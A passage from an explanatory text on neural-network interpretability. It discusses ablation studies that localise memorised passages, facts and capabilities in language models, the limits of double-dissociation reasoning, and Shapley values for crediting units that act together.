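| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

When the encoding is localised, as it is here, ablation removes the memorised labels and slightly raises accuracy on new images. With ten classes, random guessing would reproduce about 10% of the wrong labels, so a network that reproduces 3% or less is probably giving the true class instead. The CIFAR-10 network also lost the labels of some photographs that were supposed to be correctly labelled. Most of these were ambiguous, unusual or in fact mislabelled, so the network may have memorised them too.

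The separation is imperfect and depends on the size of the shared group. On CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the units shared and a tenth tied to each example, 2.9% of the wrong labels remained after removal. With six-tenths shared and two-tenths tied, 6.9% remained. The experiment shows that removal works when the researcher already knows which units to remove, but it doesn't test whether a ranking would have found them.

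Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*. For their first benchmark, INJ, they took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a small random share of a model's MLP neurons and trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether five localisation methods could find those neurons.

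The best method, Hard Concrete, learns a number $m$ between 0 and 1 for each neuron, which scales the neuron's activation, while the model's own weights stay frozen:

$$\min_m \; \ell(x) + \lambda \sum_l R(m^l)$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the loss on the memorised sentence, $R$ penalises every neuron in layer $l$ that stays switched on, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The neurons that stay on are those most needed to keep the loss low. When Chang and colleagues had trained 0.1% of the neurons and the method selected 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the trained neurons in three of the four models. Random selection would find 0.5% of them. But because the method selects five times as many neurons as were trained, at least four-fifths of its selections are wrong.

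The second benchmark, DEL, used text that models had memorised during ordinary training. For each passage, the researchers removed the neurons a method had chosen and counted how many tokens the model could still reproduce, both in that passage and in other memorised passages. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the neurons chosen by Hard Concrete.

| Model | Neurons removed | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
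|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.1% | 34.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.5% | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.1% | 29.2 | 3.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.5% | 57.7 | 14.7 |

Removing random neurons lowered scores by at most half a point. In Pythia, removing five times as many neurons doubled the damage to the target but nearly quadrupled the damage to other passages, so the extra neurons were much less specific to the target. Removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method can't separate related passages, or the model uses some of the same neurons for all of them.

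The DEL benchmark favours Hard Concrete, which chooses neurons by their effect on the same passage whose deletion DEL measures. The INJ benchmark doesn't have this bias, because the right neurons are known independently. The five methods rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which is a good reason to trust DEL too.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether a memory sits in one layer. In GPT-2 XL, they removed 0.1% of the neurons in every layer but the lowest, about 300 in total, and compared this with removing the same number from a single layer. Removing neurons across layers erased the passage far better than removing them from any single layer except layer 1, where the removal also did great harm to other passages. A memorised passage therefore seems to depend on a small share of the neurons, scattered through the network like the cells that Lashley could not rule out. Whether to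 call this localised depends on whether one counts neurons or layers.

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* claims that a later method, Balanced Subnet, is more precise. It removes memorised text from a model's weights while preserving performance on target tasks. Preserving general performance is a weaker test of specificity than leaving other memorised passages intact.

### Single facts and whole capabilities

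Unlike a memorised passage, a fact can be worded in many ways. In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods for locating facts give the same location when the wording changes. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 1,000 facts four times, for example turning "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" into "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is". They then located each version in GPT-J and compared the results in pairs.

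Huang and colleagues compared what three methods selected for two versions of a fact. A method that looks for "knowledge neurons" chose 15.3 neurons per prompt on average, and 37.3% of them were the same for both versions. The overlap was 32.7% for causal tracing, which they represented by its top three layers, and 7.2% for a method that looks for chains of connected components. The paper's introduction matches these percentages to the methods differently, but its main text and final comparison both match them as given here. Huang and colleagues conclude that individual facts cannot be localised.

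The 37% overlap between neurons doesn't support such a strong conclusion. GPT-J has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so two random sets of 15 would overlap by roughly 0.003%. The observed overlap is more than ten thousand times that, or five or six shared neurons per pair. These could represent the fact while the rest deal with the wording. A fairer test would be to remove only the shared neurons and try a sixth wording. The evidence from layers is weaker, because two random sets of three of the 28 layers would overlap by 11%.

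Their ablation also measures only whether the right answer's probability fell, so a fall from 0.900 to 0.899 counts as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.1. Setting random neurons to zero lowered the probability for 82.6% of facts, compared with 72.4% for the knowledge neurons, but this doesn't show which neurons mattered more.

Huang and colleagues propose that whole capabilities, such as mathematics, can be localised instead. They averaged each neuron's effect over many problems of one kind and kept the neurons with extreme values. When they did this separately on two halves of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 96.42% of the selected neurons in Llama-2-7B were the same. The comparison with single facts isn't fair, because an average over hundreds of problems will be more stable than a score from one prompt, whatever the neurons do. Neurons that are important for all text would also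 be selected every time.

The ablation results suggest that many of the neurons are of this general kind. The table shows the change in Llama-2-7B's accuracy, in percentage points, on two sentiment tests (Emotion and IMDB) and one programming test.

| Neurons removed | Emotion | IMDB | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for mathematics | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Selected for Emotion | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
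| Selected for code | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |

Removing the mathematics neurons harmed both sentiment tests slightly more than removing the neurons selected for Emotion. The ablation couldn't show that the mathematics neurons matter for mathematics, because the intact model already scored zero on GSM8K. Removing random neurons lowered the Emotion score by only 0.13 points, so the selected neurons are certainly important, but a stable selection may still not be specific to one task.

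### Double dissociation without separate modules

The last two rows of that table show a double dissociation for IMDB and code alone. Removing the Emotion neurons harms IMDB far more than removing the code neurons does, while removing the code neurons harms code somewhat more than removing the Emotion neurons does. The pattern disappears when Emotion replaces IMDB as the sentiment test.

Psychologists value double dissociations because a difference in difficulty can't explain them. If birds are just harder to recognise than cats, damage may impair bird recognition first, but no lesion should impair cat recognition and spare bird recognition. Psychologists have traditionally concluded from a double dissociation that the two abilities depend on separate modules.

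Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, showed that two lesions can have opposite effects on two kinds of words even when the network has no separate component for either. He damaged a network that pronounced written words by way of their meaning, and found that some lesions mainly impaired concrete words and others mainly abstract ones. *Commentary on Thomas* explains why. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections, through which a layer's activity feeds back into itself, and were hurt more when those were damaged. Abstract words relied more on the feed-forward connections from spelling to meaning, so damage there hurt them more.

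Invented numbers show how clean the result can look. Suppose a word needs a score of at least 5:

| Word | From feed-forward connections | From recurrent connections | Feed-forward removed | Recurrent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 3 | 7 | 7, correct | 3, wrong |
| Abstract | 7 | 3 | 3, wrong | 7, correct |

The scores show that both sets of connections serve both kinds of word, in different proportions, although accuracy alone suggests that each set serves only one kind. The dissociation is evidence that the two kinds of word depend on each set to different degrees, but it isn't evidence of separate modules.

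Chance can produce an apparent double dissociation even when there is only one mechanism. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a single-mechanism network in which apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose someone makes 1,000 random lesions, and the difference between the damage to two tasks is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. About 23 lesions will harm the first task by at least 10 points more than the second, and about 23 will do the reverse. One lesion from each group, presented together, would look like a double dissociation. Plaut raised a related concern about studies of single patients, because lesions of the same size in his network differed in their effects.

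The ablation test has some protection against this because the researcher chooses units by their similarity to the target before she sees any damage. She loses this protection if she tries many targets and reports the best pair, or if she picks units by the effect of removing them. Network size also matters. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* raises the question of how dissociations in small networks trained on two tasks would scale up to more realistic ones. If each unit contributes a little and independently, the effects of random lesions should vary less, relative to their average, as the number of removed units grows. This would not hold if a few keystone neurons had much larger effects than the rest.

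Chater argues that double dissociation is not a reliable general way to reveal a system's structure, and that each case needs to be judged using other evidence. Much of that evidence is easy to obtain in an artificial network, including the scores behind the accuracies, the spread of results across random sets of units, and the effect of each removal on more than two tasks.

### Averaging over combined lesions

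Removing units one at a time also misses how they act together. One of the five methods Chang and colleagues tested removed each neuron on its own and ranked the neurons by the resulting damage. Although this was the most direct measure of a single neuron's importance, removing the top-ranked neurons together did less harm to the target passage than removing the neurons that the Hard Concrete method had chosen jointly.

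The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, takes combinations into account. Let $v(S)$ be the network's performance when only the units in the set $S$ are intact and the other units under study are ablated. With $n$ units in all, the value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

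The researcher starts with every unit ablated and restores them one by one in a random order, recording how much performance improves when unit $i$ returns. The value of unit $i$ is the average of this improvement over all possible orders. The values of all the units add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every unit ablated.

For two units, a unit's Shapley value averages the effect of removing it from the intact pair and the effect of restoring it when both are off. In the OR circuit from the discussion of patching, removing a unit has an effect of 0 and restoring it has an effect of 1, so each unit gets 0.5. In the AND circuit the two effects are swapped, so each unit also gets 0.5. The Shapley value therefore assigns credit to backup units that single ablations miss, but it doesn't show whether the units can substitute for each other or are both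 needed.

It also works in the example of the 100 units, even if a researcher measures only accuracy. Removing any one unit from the intact network changes nothing, so single ablations give each unit an importance of zero. But when she restores the units in a random order, the network's answer becomes correct once the 61st is restored. Every unit is equally likely to be the 61st, so each gets a value of 0.01, and the effective number of units is 100.

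An exact calculation requires testing every combination of units, which means about a million combinations for 20 units and is infeasible for a whole layer. The researcher would instead sample random orders and treat each group of units as a single unit. With 50 groups and 1,000 orders, this would take about 50,000 evaluations of the network. Most of the groups would be ablated in many of these evaluations, so the network's behaviour may reflect general damage more than anything about the target. Repeating the calculation on an unrelated task would show how much of a group's value is general.

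Units can have equal Shapley values and still be redundant. Twenty exact copies of a unit would share the credit equally, and so would twenty units that each supply a twentieth of the score. The researcher can distinguish these cases by ablating all but one of the units. The network still works normally if the units are copies, but loses almost all of its score if each supplies a twentieth.
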